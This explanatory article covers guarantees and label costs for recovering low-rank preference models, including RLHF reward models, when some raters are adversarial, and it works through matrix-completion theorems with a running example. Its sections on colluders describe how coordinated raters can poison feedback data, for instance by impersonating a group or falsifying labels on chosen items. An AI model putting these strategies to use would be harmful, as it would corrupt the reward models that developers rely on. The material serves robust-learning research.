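# Recovering low-rank preference models when a constant fraction of raters are adversarial: guarantees and label costs

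## What are a preference model, a low-rank matrix and an adversarial rater?

Robust preference recovery is the problem of working out what a large group of people prefer from a few labels each, when some of them answer to mislead. It comes up wherever an organiser collects more opinions than anyone can check, such as film ratings, product reviews, peer grades in online courses, and the human feedback companies use to train AI systems. The best-studied approach puts the labels in a table with one row per item and one column per rater. An algorithm then fills in the empty cells by assuming that a few underlying tastes explain the honest raters' columns. From 2008 onwards, mathematicians proved that this works well when every rater is honest. It is harder to say whether it still works, and how many labels it needs, when a fixed share of raters, perhaps one in five, is dishonest.

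### How human feedback trains an AI system

A language model first learns to predict text, which does not by itself make its answers helpful or safe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the stages that usually follow. The developer fine-tunes the model on good answers written by people. People then judge the model's own answers, and the developer uses their judgements to fit a second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that is higher for responses people are likely to prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards responses with higher scores, with a penalty for moving far from the fine-tuned version. Because this last stage uses the scores in place of the raters' judgements, anyone who distorts the reward model also distorts what the language model is trained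 to do.

Some of these raters are crowd workers whom developers reach through an intermediary. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card for the model Claude Opus 5 that it partners with data work platforms to engage workers for "preference selection", among other tasks.

A label is one judgement by one rater. It can be a scalar rating, such as 70 out of 100, or a pairwise comparison, in which the rater sees two responses and picks the better one. Developers also collect longer rankings and written critiques, but comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit standard probability models, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models, describes how people use a 0–100 scale differently, so one rater's 60 may be another's 80. Comparisons avoid this problem, but they do not record how much better the preferred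 response was.

The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. Give each item i a score s_i. The chance that a rater prefers item i to item j is then

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

If one answer has a score of 2 and another a score of 1, the first wins with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability because the formula uses only the difference between them, so no number of comparisons can reveal the absolute level of a score.

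A developer trains a reward model by searching for the scores that make the collected comparisons most probable. This is logistic regression on score differences (*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 book on deep learning theory). The reward model computes each score from a vector that the language model uses to represent the prompt and response. The number of entries in that vector is the feature dimension, d. Liu and colleagues list d as 768 for the small version of GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3.

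The formula gives every rater the same scores, but real raters differ. A pooled reward model therefore fits an average rater who, as *PEBS* points out, matches no actual person. One remedy is low-rank reward modelling, which *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on. The developer learns a few shared reward functions and describes each rater by a short list of weights on them. This is an example of a low-rank preference model, which predicts any rater's opinion of any item from a small number of shared tastes.

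### The rating matrix and its rank

*Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (Candès and Recht, 2008) uses the example of a survey in which many people have skipped many questions, and the goal is to guess the missing answers. An educated guess is possible only if the answers have a pattern, which here is low rank.

Suppose four raters score four chatbot answers from 0 to 100, and all of them care only about accuracy.

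| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Answer 2 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Answer 3 | 60 | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Answer 4 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 100 |

This rating matrix has rank 1 because every column is a multiple of the same list: 10, 20, 30, 40. Ben is a stern marker and Dev a generous one, but their scores differ only by a multiplier. If Dev had labelled only answer 2, we could divide his score of 50 by 20 to get his multiplier, 2.5, and then calculate his other three scores.

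Brevity can matter as well. The four answers have accuracy 10, 20, 30 and 40, and brevity 40, 10, 20 and 0. Ana's score for each answer is twice its accuracy, Carla's is twice its brevity, Ben's is the sum of the two, and Dev's is twice its accuracy plus its brevity.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 60 |
| Answer 2 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Answer 3 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 80 |
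| Answer 4 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 80 |

The rank r is the smallest number of taste dimensions needed to build every honest column by scaling and adding. The rank here is 2, because it takes two lists to generate these columns.

Suppose Dev has labelled only answers 1 and 2. His column must be x times Ana's plus y times Carla's. His two labels give 20x + 80y = 60 and 40x + 20y = 50, so x = 1 and y = 0.5. His missing scores are then 60 + 20 = 80 and 80 + 0 = 80, as in the table. The calculation doesn't require knowing that the two tastes are accuracy and brevity.

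In practice no rater's column is complete, so an algorithm has to work out the tastes and the weights together from scattered entries. This may be possible because a low-rank matrix contains far less information than its size suggests. *Matrix Completion with Noise* (Candès and Plan, 2009) explains that a matrix with m rows, n columns and rank r depends on only r(m + n − r) free numbers. The second table has 16 entries but depends on 12 numbers, while a rank-5 matrix of 1,000 items and 1,000 raters has a million entries but depends on only 9,975. Honest raters must supply somewhat more labels than this count, partly because chance leaves gaps in who labels what.

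### Incoherence

Low rank alone does not guarantee that a matrix can be recovered from some of its entries. Suppose that scores are measured from a neutral 0 and that answer 4 is in Welsh, which only Dev reads. He gives it 90, and every other entry in the table is 0. This matrix has rank 1, the lowest rank a non-zero matrix can have, but nobody could guess the 90 without asking Dev about that answer, because nothing else in the table gives any information about it. Candès and Recht also use a matrix with a single non-zero entry. An observer who sees 90% of the entries, chosen at random, still has a 10% chance of seeing only zeros.

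The incoherence μ measures how far a matrix is from this trouble. Take the r-dimensional space that the honest columns span, and for each item i let h_i be the squared length of the projection onto that space of the unit vector for item i. Roughly, h_i is the amount of the structure that rests on item i alone. It lies between 0 and 1, and over all items the values add up to r. Let g_j be the corresponding quantity for honest rater j. With m items and n honest raters,

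$$\mu=\max\left(\frac{m}{r}\max_i h_i,\ \ \frac{n}{r}\max_j g_j\right)$$

μ is the ratio of the highest load on any item or rater to the average load. It equals 1 when the load is spread evenly. In the Welsh example, one item and one rater carry the whole load, so μ = 4. The same situation in a 1,000 by 1,000 table would give μ = 1,000. The accuracy-and-brevity table has μ of about 1.67, because answer 1 has a load of 0.83 and the average is 0.5.

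When some raters are dishonest, the condition on raters is also needed to tell honest raters from dishonest ones. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2011), in *Matrix completion with column manipulation*, observe that if an honest rater's column did not lie in the span of the others, nobody could distinguish it from a corrupted one, even if every entry were visible. For example, Dev, the only reader of Welsh, would look dishonest.

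### Adversarial raters

An adversarial rater is one whose labels may be anything. Such raters may know the recovery method and how honest raters behave, and they may coordinate with one another. This worst-case assumption has a practical motive. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, mention firms that manufacture good reviews for their own products and bad ones for rivals' products, and students who might collude to inflate their grades. A guarantee against arbitrary labels also covers spammers who click at random and people who misread the instructions.

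"Honest" is also a technical term here, meaning that a rater's column fits the shared tastes, apart from noise. Chen and colleagues accept that this definition excludes some sincere people. Users whose tastes barely correlate with the majority's count as corrupted columns, and the theory guarantees only that they won't spoil the recovery of the rest. Sincere raters can also be erratic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied two datasets of human feedback in which, by their account, no one was trying to mislead. They found that dropping the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

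A single example with round numbers makes it possible to compare results that different authors state in different terms.

| Quantity | Symbol | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Items | m | 1,000 |
| Honest raters | n | 1,000 |
| Adversarial raters | | 250 |
| Honest share of all raters | α | 0.8 |
| Adversarial share of all raters | ε | 0.2 |
| Corruption ratio, adversarial to honest | γ | 0.25 |
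| Rank of the honest columns | r | 5 |
| Incoherence | μ | 1 |
| Share of items that an honest rater labels | p | varies |

Both ε and γ describe the same 250 people. ε is their number divided by the number of all raters, which is one fifth, and γ is their number divided by the number of honest raters, which is one quarter. Setting μ to 1 assumes the best case for the organiser, because no matrix can have a better value.

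#### Whole columns or scattered entries

Adversarial raters produce column corruption, meaning that no entry in their 250 columns can be trusted. The other 1,000 columns are honest. Other research studies entry corruption, in which single wrong entries are scattered over the table. In *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, Candès, Li and colleagues (2009) proved that a low-rank matrix can be recovered exactly even when a constant fraction of its entries is arbitrarily wrong, provided that the wrong entries fall at random positions and the rank is not too high. This result does not solve the problem of adversarial raters, because their corruption fills whole columns. If a fifth of all entries were wrong at random, each rater would still have about 800 correct entries out of 1,000 to help expose the wrong ones, whereas an adversarial rater's column has no trustworthy entries.

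Candès and colleagues point out that if the errors fill one column and exactly cancel its entries, no method can recover that column. Theorems about column corruption are therefore about recovering the honest columns, and sometimes identifying the corrupt ones, but not about recovering an adversarial rater's true preferences. Corrupt columns can also severely disrupt recovery of the honest ones. *Robust Matrix Completion* (Klopp, Lounici and Tsybakov, 2014), which analyses both kinds of corruption, cites earlier work in which a single corrupted column made a popular completion method fail dramatically.

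#### Who chooses the items

Labelling is self-selected when raters choose which items to label, as on a review site, and assigned when the organiser chooses. Chen and colleagues let adversarial raters, who know the entire honest matrix, choose their own items. Steinhardt and colleagues have the organiser assign each rater a random selection of items.

Suppose each honest rater labels a random tenth of the items, so p = 0.1 and each item gets about 100 honest labels. Under assigned labelling at the same rate, each item also gets about 25 adversarial labels. Under self-selection, all 250 adversarial raters can label the same item, outnumbering its honest labels by five to two, while other items get no adversarial labels.

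### What counts as success

"Recovering the preferences" can mean several things, and a theorem about one is easy to misread as a theorem about another.

The most demanding goal, which Chen and colleagues pursue, is to recover each honest rater's own preferences. In the running example with p = 0.1, this means predicting what each of 1,000 people would have said about the roughly 900 items they never labelled. Steinhardt and colleagues want a single shared list of the best items by the organiser's own standard, and they assume that reliable raters roughly agree with that standard. A shared ranking can differ from every rater's own ranking. In the accuracy-and-brevity table, the average scores are 52.5, 35, 57.5 and 50, which puts answer 3 first, although Ana likes answer 4 best and Carla likes answer 1 best. Liu and colleagues regard the choice between an average, a subgroup and a personal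 target as the central statistical difficulty when raters differ.

The remaining goal is to identify the adversarial raters, since a platform may want to ban them. This is partly separate from recovering preferences. If Dev were adversarial and labelled only answers 1 and 2, any two numbers he chose would fit some mixture of Ana's and Carla's tastes, so he could not be identified as adversarial from his column alone. With rank 5, the same typically holds for anyone who labels five items or fewer. Chen and colleagues count a recovery as successful even if it misses such raters, because a column that is consistent with honest rating does not distort the completion of the others.

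Recovery can also be exact or approximate. In exact recovery, the algorithm returns every missing honest entry without error, which requires noiseless labels. Candès and Recht prove that this is possible in some settings with honest raters. With noisy labels, only approximate recovery can be expected, and Candès and Plan show that the error then stays in proportion to the noise. Comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry-Luce model are random, so a finite number of them cannot determine the scores exactly, though they may determine the order.

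Approximate guarantees need careful reading when some raters are adversarial. Klopp and colleagues bound the average squared error over the whole table, and one term in their bound is the share of corrupted columns. In the running example that term is 0.2, and more honest labels do not shrink it. A low average error can also hide large errors on a single item. If 250 colluding raters falsify the predictions for one item, they spoil one in a thousand of the honest entries, which barely changes the average but may be all they wanted.

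### What counts as cost

Labels can be counted per rater or in total, and the choice can affect how expensive a scheme looks. Labels per rater measure the burden on one person, which is limited by that person's patience. At p = 0.1, each honest rater in the running example gives about 100 labels. The total determines what the organiser has to pay. If the adversarial raters label at the same rate, the total is about 125,000 labels. The 25,000 from adversarial raters are worse than useless, but the organiser pays for them too because nobody knows in advance which they are. In the scheme of Steinhardt and colleagues, the number of labels per rater does not increase when the numbers of raters and items grow together, but the total still rises with every rater who joins.

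The third quantity to count is trusted labels, which come from the organiser or another source known to be honest. They are usually scarce because an expert has to produce each one. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) defines a general setting of this kind, in which a small "verified" set accompanies a much larger one where only a share α of the data is genuine. When raters' tastes differ, it also matters whose labels the organiser has verified. An expert's score for answer 4 in the accuracy-and-brevity table would not by itself show whether a particular rater agrees with Ana, who gave it 80, or with Carla, who gave it 0.

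## How many labels are needed when every rater is honest?

Removing the 250 adversarial raters from the running example leaves a table of 1,000 items by 1,000 honest raters, with rank 5 and incoherence 1. Any extra labels required for robustness are in addition to those needed to recover this table.

### The least that any method needs

This table depends on 9,975 free numbers, about ten per rater. Candès and Tao (2009), in *The Power of Convex Relaxation*, point out that with fewer than 9,975 labels, infinitely many rank-5 tables can fit the labels, whichever entries the organiser sees.

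Ten labels per rater are still too few when their positions are random. Suppose the raters form five groups of 200, and each group cares about its own 200 items and scores everything else 0. Raters in a group agree on which of its items they like and which they dislike, and all these preferences are equally strong. The table of scores has rank 5 and incoherence 1. If nobody in the group that cares about an item labels it, no method can tell whether that group likes it. At ten labels per rater (p = 0.01), this happens to each item with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so it affects an expected 134 or so of the 1,000 items. At 50 labels per rater, the expected number falls to 0.035.

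Collectors of picture cards have the same trouble: the last few cards take a disproportionate number of packets. It adds a logarithm to the label count. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a square table, any algorithm whatsoever can return the wrong tastes with probability at least 1/16 if

$$p\le\frac{\mu r\log(2n)}{2n}$$

where the logarithm is natural. In the running example the right-hand side is 5 × 7.6/2,000 = 0.019, which is about 19 labels per rater and 19,000 in total. Doubling the incoherence would double both. The bound is a floor and a fairly low one. A similar theorem by Candès and Tao implies that no method can complete every table of this kind with 90% reliability from fewer than about 42 labels per rater.

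### Nuclear norm minimisation

Given enough labels, the natural rule is to pick the lowest-rank table that matches them. But Candès and Tao knew of no algorithm that could do this in practical time for tables much larger than ten by ten.

The standard way round the difficulty starts by splitting a table into layers. Any table is a sum of rank-1 tables whose patterns are at right angles to one another, and each layer has a strength, its singular value. The rank is the number of layers with non-zero strength. The nuclear norm is the sum of the strengths. Candès and Recht proposed minimising this sum in place of the rank:

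$$\text{minimise}\ \sum_k \sigma_k(X)\quad\text{subject to}\quad X_{ij}=M_{ij}\ \text{for every labelled entry}$$

Here M is the true table, X is a candidate for it, and σ_k(X) is the strength of X's kth layer. The nuclear norm is convex, meaning that the norm of a weighted average of two tables is never higher than the same weighted average of their norms. A search that keeps reducing the norm therefore cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not the global minimum, and standard software can solve the problem.

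Ana and Ben, for example, are two of the raters who care only about accuracy. Ana gave answers 3 and 4 scores of 60 and 80, and Ben gave answer 3 a score of 30. If Ben's missing score for answer 4 is 40, the two-by-two table has rank 1 and a nuclear norm of 111.8. The norm would be 114.0 with a score of 30 and 120.8 with a score of 50. It is smallest at 40, the correct score.

The substitute can also fail. Suppose the known scores are Ana's 20 and 80 for answers 1 and 4, and Ben's 10 for answer 1. Ben's missing score is again 40, but the nuclear norm is 92.2 there and reaches its minimum of 90.0 at 20, so the method returns 20. With these three labels, one large and two small, the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm is not the one with the lowest rank. The theorems give conditions under which the two are the same.

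Candès and Recht proved in 2008 that about n^1.2 r log n random labels suffice for most n by n tables of modest rank. Candès and Tao replaced the extra power of n with logarithms, at first as many as six. Recht (2009), in *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion*, cut these to two and gave an explicit constant. In his theorem, nuclear norm minimisation returns the exact table with high probability if the total number of labels N satisfies

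$$N\ge 32\,\max(\mu,\mu_1^2)\,r\,(m+n)\,\beta\log^2(2n)$$

where n is at least m. The number β, which must exceed 1, buys a higher probability of success with more labels. The number μ₁ is a second measure of how evenly the table spreads its information, and lies between 1 and μ√r. Chen and colleagues later showed that a bound of the same form holds without it. For a square table, dividing by n leaves about r log² n labels per rater, times a constant.

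The proof has two parts. First, every possible change to the tastes or the weights must alter at least one labelled entry, so that no other table close to the true one matches all the labels. Recht shows that random labels achieve this with only one logarithmic factor in the number of labels. Second, there must be a certificate, an auxiliary table that is zero wherever there is no label and whose existence proves that every other table matching the labels has a larger nuclear norm.

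The constant in Recht's theorem greatly increases the number of labels required. With μ and μ₁ both equal to 1, and β as low as it can go, the theorem requires more than 18 million labels for the running example, although the whole table has only a million entries. A square table of rank 5 must have more than about 41,000 items and as many raters before the theorem requires fewer labels than the table has entries. Without the constant, r log²(2n) comes to about 289 labels per rater, which indicates the scale but is not a guarantee. Fewer labels than the theorem requires are probably enough in practice. Candès and Recht ran the method on random 40 by 40 and 50 by 50 tables, 50 times at each setting, and it succeeded and failed at much the same settings for both sizes. They took this as a sign that their conditions were conservative.

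### Comparisons instead of scores

These theorems assume that raters report exact scores. *Preference Completion* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) only requires each rater to say which of two items is better. It assumes that each rater has a separate column of hidden scores and answers according to the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. The method looks for the score table that best predicts the collected answers among tables whose nuclear norm is below a chosen limit.

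Their main theorem bounds how much worse the resulting predictions are, on average over all raters and all pairs of items, than those of the best table within the limit. For N comparisons the expected shortfall is at most

$$C\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\lambda(m+n)}{N}}\;\log(m+n)$$

Here C is a constant, κ measures how unevenly the comparisons fall across raters and items, and λ is roughly proportional to the rank. The shortfall becomes small once N is well above r(m + n) log²(m + n), or r(1 + m/n) log²(m + n) comparisons per rater. A second theorem shows that for every algorithm there is some table on which the shortfall is on the order of the square root alone. Up to logarithmic factors, about r(1 + m/n) comparisons per rater are therefore both necessary and sufficient.

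The formula shows what happens as more raters join. With 1,000 items and rank 5, leaving out constants and logarithms, it gives:

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 5,500 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 5.5 | 55,000 |

As raters are added, each rater's share of the comparisons falls towards r, because more people share the work of learning about the items, but the total keeps rising. In the running example, the squared logarithm would raise the number of comparisons per rater from 10 to about 580. These figures are not directly comparable with the 19 labels above, which are a minimum for exact recovery from exact scores, because Park's theorem guarantees only good predictions on average. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons.

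Learning each rater's preferences separately takes far more comparisons. Park and colleagues estimate about r m log m per rater, which is 34,500 here. That seems too high, since a single column always has rank 1. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives order m, or 1,000 before constants and logarithms, which is consistent with the 999 independent differences among one rater's scores for 1,000 items. The same paper finds that pooling raters can make the number per rater independent of the problem's size, apart from logarithms, but only when the number of raters is about the square of the number of items, or a million raters for 1,000 items.

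Lu and Negahban (2014), in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, estimate the scores themselves. Their method also fits a table that makes the answers probable, but it adds a penalty proportional to the nuclear norm, whereas Park's method sets a limit on the norm. They fix each rater's average score at zero, because comparisons depend only on differences between scores, and they assume that no score is extreme. The squared error in the scores is then of order r d log d/N, where d is the average of m and n, so doubling the number of comparisons N halves it.

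In the running example, r d log d is about 34,500, or 35 comparisons per rater, so useful accuracy takes some multiple of 35 comparisons per rater. In simulations of square tables with sides from 100 to 250 and rank 4, the error curves for all sizes nearly coincided when the number of comparisons was measured in units of r d log d, as the theory predicts.

Both methods become slow on large tables. A faster alternative stores only the items' features and the raters' weights and improves them step by step. Sankagiri, Etesami and Grossglauser (2025), in *Recommendations from Sparse Comparison Data*, prove that this method converges quickly with a few comparisons per rater if it starts close enough to the answer.

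### What a one-bit answer loses

Lu and Negahban show that the number of comparisons needed is of the same order as the number of ratings needed. This holds even though a rater who scores 20 items has implicitly made 190 comparisons, which, as they note, could suggest that many more comparisons than ratings would be needed.

Raters' choices can show how far apart two items' scores are because raters are inconsistent. If a rater always chose the better item, a gap of 1 and a gap of 50 would produce identical answers. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the rater sometimes chooses the worse item, and does so more often when the gap is small, so how often this happens indicates the size of the gap. Davenport, Plan and colleagues (2012), in *1-Bit Matrix Completion*, study the related case of like-or-dislike answers about single items and compare the noise to dithering, in which engineers add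 noise to a signal before rounding it. They show that without noise, very different tables of scores can give the same answers even if every rater judges every item. When the noise is comparable in size to the scores, a method that uses only the one-bit answers can achieve an error of the same order as one that uses the unrounded noisy scores.

The Fisher information of a comparison measures how much one answer reveals about the gap between two items' scores. In this model it equals P(1 − P), where P is the chance that the first item wins, so it is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.20 for a gap of 1. A scalar rating with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2 also provides 0.25 about its score. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *Low Rank for Rank*, note that the information from a comparison stays above a fixed positive level if the scores are bounded. A comparison then provides at least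 a fixed fraction of the information in a noisy rating however large the table grows, so switching to comparisons changes the number of labels needed by only a constant factor.

The constant can be very large if scores are extreme. At a gap of 10 the worse item wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and at a gap of 12 about once in 163,000, so telling these gaps apart takes a very large number of answers. For this reason, a factor in Lu and Negahban's error bound rises from about 9.5 when scores lie between −1 and 1 to about 22,000 when they lie between −5 and 5. Davenport and colleagues prove that, for like-or-dislike answers, exponential growth with the score range is unavoidable. An organiser who only wants the order of the items can largely ignore this, since both gaps put them in the same order.

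On real ratings, using comparisons instead of scores may lose nothing. Park and colleagues converted the star ratings of 943 people on 1,682 films into comparisons. A rival method that also used the difference in stars between the two films predicted held-out preferences no better than their method, which used only the comparisons. One explanation, from Gunasekar, Koyejo and Ghosh (2016) in *Preference Completion from Partial Rankings*, is that rounding to whole stars and other distortions in how people use a scale can raise the rank of the recorded scores well above that of the underlying preferences, which makes the extra detail in a scalar rating partly misleading.

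### Why pooling saves labels and exposes raters to one another

Separating tastes from weights reduces the number of labels needed. A rater considered alone has 1,000 unknown scores. Once the other raters' labels have determined the five tastes, only five weights are unknown, and a handful of labels can determine them. The same idea works when the rows and columns stand for something else. Li and colleagues pooled comparisons of thirty language models across ten kinds of task. When comparisons were scarce, pooling identified the best models for each task much more reliably than fitting each task alone. Low-rank reward models save labels in the same way.

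Even with pooling, personal predictions still require labels. Park and colleagues used Netflix data to compare their personalised rankings with a single ranking for everyone. They scored each ranking by how well its top ten matched a person's own ratings, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Ratings per person | Personalised | One ranking for all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.713 | 0.761 |
| 50 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
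| 100 | 0.801 | 0.766 |

With 20 ratings each, people were better off with the common ranking. Personalisation only caught up at about 50.

Pooling also lets each rater's labels affect the predictions for everyone else. Suppose that, of the four raters who care only about accuracy, only Ana has labelled answer 4. From her score of 80, the method predicts 40 for Ben, 60 for Carla and 100 for Dev. If she enters 0 instead, all three predictions drop to 0. The table still has rank 1 and matches every label, so the organiser cannot detect the false label from the data. If the organiser had fitted each rater separately, Ana's false label would have affected nobody else, but the organiser could not have predicted the other three scores.

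Honest labels on the same item would contradict Ana's label, but standard nuclear norm minimisation cannot favour them. It must match every label exactly, including the false ones, and it adjusts the unlabelled entries to fit. Collecting fewer labels also leaves fewer honest ones to contradict a false one. At 19 labels per rater, each item in the running example receives about 19 honest labels, so twenty colluding raters who can choose which items they label would outnumber the honest raters on any typical item.

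## What can be recovered when a fraction of the columns is arbitrary?

With the 250 adversarial raters back in the running example, the organiser has a table of 1,000 items by 1,250 raters and does not know which 1,000 columns come from honest raters. Chen and colleagues developed a completion method for this situation, called Manipulator Pursuit. They proved that it can withstand a certain number of adversarial raters, and also proved a limit that no method can exceed. Because of this limit, on some tables that fit the running example, no method can recover the honest raters' tastes exactly, however many labels those raters give.

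### Manipulator Pursuit

The method treats the table M as the sum of two tables, L and C. L has low rank and contains the honest columns. C contains corrections and is zero except in the columns of adversarial raters. Ideally the organiser would look for the L of lowest rank and the C with the fewest non-zero columns. Manipulator Pursuit replaces both counts with convex substitutes, as nuclear norm minimisation does for the rank:

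$$\text{minimise}\ \|L\|_*+\lambda\sum_j\|C_j\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{ij}+C_{ij}=M_{ij}\ \text{for every labelled entry}$$

The first term is the nuclear norm of L. The second is the sum of the lengths of the columns of C, where a column's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The number λ sets the penalty for correcting a column. The method flags a rater as adversarial if that rater's column of C is non-zero in the solution.

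λ determines how many raters must share a taste for the method to treat it as genuine. Suppose that every cell is visible and that k raters submit identical columns of length 1, at right angles to everyone else's. Leaving these columns in L adds √k to the objective through the nuclear norm, while moving them to C adds λk. Minimizing the objective therefore keeps the group in L if k is above 1/λ² and flags all k raters if it is below. With λ = 0.1, the threshold is 100 raters. The method can therefore work only if the colluders are fewer than the honest holders of each taste.

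Before solving this problem, the organiser trims the data. If a rater has labelled more than a share ρ of the items, the organiser keeps only a random subset of their labels, enough to cover that share. Otherwise an adversarial rater who labelled all 1,000 items would supply ten times as many labels as an honest rater who labelled 100. Banning prolific raters would also remove some honest ones. The best ρ is close to the honest observation rate, which the organiser can estimate from the median rater as long as most raters are honest.

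With trimming, the corruption ratio the method can tolerate in theory falls only in proportion to p, rather than with the square of p as in an earlier version without it. Chen and colleagues also ran simulations on 400 by 400 tables of rank 2, in which the adversarial raters and a third of the honest ones filled in every cell. Trimming often made the errors much smaller and allowed for more adversarial raters.

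### What the guarantee covers

The theorem assumes that the honest columns have rank r and incoherence μ, and that each honest rater labels each item independently with probability at least p. Adversarial raters may enter any labels in any cells, but the honest raters' choice of items must be independent of those labels. On a review site, colluders can often see which items other people have rated and choose their labels in response, which would break this condition. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the method would still work without the condition, although their proof needs it.

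Success means that the method returns every honest column without error, finds the correct space of tastes and flags no honest rater. With ρ equal to p, this happens with probability at least 1 − 20(m + n)⁻⁵ if

$$p\ge c_1\frac{\mu r\log^2(m+n)}{\min(m,n)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\gamma\le c_2\frac{p}{(\mu r)^{3/2}\log^3(m+n)}$$

The theorem does not give values for the constants c₁ and c₂. The condition on p has the same form as the one for honest raters alone, so the extra requirement for robustness is the condition on γ.

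Because of the cubed logarithm, this guarantee does not cover a constant fraction of adversarial raters as the table grows. If the table grows from a thousand items and a thousand honest raters to a million of each, while p, r and μ stay the same, the tolerable ratio of adversarial to honest raters drops to about a seventh. The tolerable number of adversarial raters rises by a factor of about 144, while the number of honest raters rises by a factor of 1,000.

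The theorem guarantees nothing at the size of the running example, because it requires λ to lie in a range that is empty at that size. With 100 labels per honest rater, ρ equal to p and a single adversarial rater, λ would have to be above 0.87 and below 0.01. Even if the honest raters labelled every item, it would have to be above 0.27 and below 0.01. As with Recht's theorem for honest raters, the constants make the guarantee far more pessimistic than the method's behaviour in simulations.

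### How colluders can defeat every method

The other theorem is about all methods, including ones that nobody has invented. For square tables, every method returns the wrong tastes on some table, with probability at least 1/16, if

$$\gamma\ge\frac{2p}{\mu r}$$

The proof constructs such a table. Suppose p = 0.1 and the honest raters form the five separate groups of 200 described earlier, where each group gives a 0 to every item outside its own 200. Everyone in one group would give item X a 1, but only about 20 of them have labelled it. Raters from the other four groups have given it about 80 labels, all 0, which provide no information about the first group's opinion.

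Then 40 colluders join. They copy the group's scores on every other item, but about 20 of them score X −1. The organiser sees roughly 20 likes and 20 dislikes from raters who agree about everything else, and cannot tell which raters are honest. The organiser therefore cannot tell whether the roughly 180 honest members of the group who have not labelled X would like it.

The figure of 1/16 is a cautious estimate. In the proof, the number of colluders who label X has the same distribution as the number of honest group members who do. With probability at least 1/8, the data fit a false table at least as well as the true one. In those cases, the best possible guess is wrong at least half the time, so the overall probability of error is at least 1/16.

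The rank matters because only one in five of the honest labels on X comes from someone who cares about it. Higher incoherence also helps the colluders by allowing smaller groups. The platform's size does not protect it. If there are as many items as honest raters and each honest rater gives 100 labels, 40 colluders are enough whether there are a thousand honest raters or a million. This version of the attack requires about half of the colluders to label X, which they could not arrange if the organiser assigned the items.

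In the running example γ is 0.25 and μr is 5, so the theorem rules out exact recovery for any p up to 0.625. Each honest rater would have to label more than 625 of the 1,000 items, compared with a minimum of about 19 when all raters are honest.

Even 625 labels would not be enough. The proof as written uses p ≤ 1/2, a condition that the theorem omits, but a simpler argument covers every p in this case. The 250 colluders outnumber a whole group of 200 honest raters, so 200 of them can impersonate that group, labelling items at the same random rate and differing only on X. The organiser then cannot tell which of the two groups is honest, and has an even chance of trusting the wrong one. This is true at any observation rate, and also if the organiser assigns the items.

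Combining the two arguments gives the number of colluders that can defeat every method on some table with 1,000 items, 1,000 honest raters, rank 5 and incoherence 1:

| Labels per honest rater | Colluders |
|---|---|
| 50 | 20 |
| 100 | 40 |
| 250 | 100 |
| 500 or more | 200 |

More labels therefore improve robustness only up to 500 per rater. Beyond that, the size of the smallest group of raters who share a taste limits robustness.

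This attack does limited damage, however. An organiser who does not try to decide which camp is honest can complete the table with six tastes instead of five, counting the colluders' taste as the sixth. Any honest rater who has labelled a disputed item then shows which camp they agree with, so colluders are easier to separate from the honest raters when they lie about more items. At p = 0.1, if only one item is disputed, 90% of the group have not labelled it and remain ambiguous. If the colluders falsify 50 items, only about 0.5% of the group have labelled none of them.

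### When every cell is filled

Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, had already found the ceiling of 200 adversarial raters for tables with no missing entries. If the honest columns have rank r, no method can always separate the honest raters from the rest once the adversarial share ε reaches 1/(r + 1). For rank 5 that share is one sixth, or 200 adversarial raters beside 1,000 honest ones. The running example's share of one fifth is above this limit.

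Their method, Outlier Pursuit, solves the same convex problem as Manipulator Pursuit, without trimming and with every entry visible. It finds the correct space of tastes and identifies the adversarial raters outside it if

$$\gamma\le\frac{9}{121}\cdot\frac{1}{\mu r}$$

This bound has no logarithm, so at a fixed rank and incoherence it covers a constant fraction of adversarial raters, however large the table. In the running example, it allows 14 adversarial raters. Between 14 and 200, the theorem does not guarantee recovery, but the ceiling does not rule it out.

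*Thresholding based Efficient Outlier Robust PCA* (Cherapanamjeri, Jain and Netrapalli, 2017) gives a faster method. It alternates between estimating the tastes and setting aside columns that fit the estimate badly or influence it too much. Its running time is close to that of estimating the tastes when all raters are honest. The tolerable share of adversarial raters has the same form but a smaller constant. It is at most 1/(128μr) of all raters, or one rater in the running example.

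These results are of limited use to an organiser who wants to predict missing preferences, because they require every honest rater to label all 1,000 items, which leaves nothing to predict. The organiser may still want to know which raters to trust.

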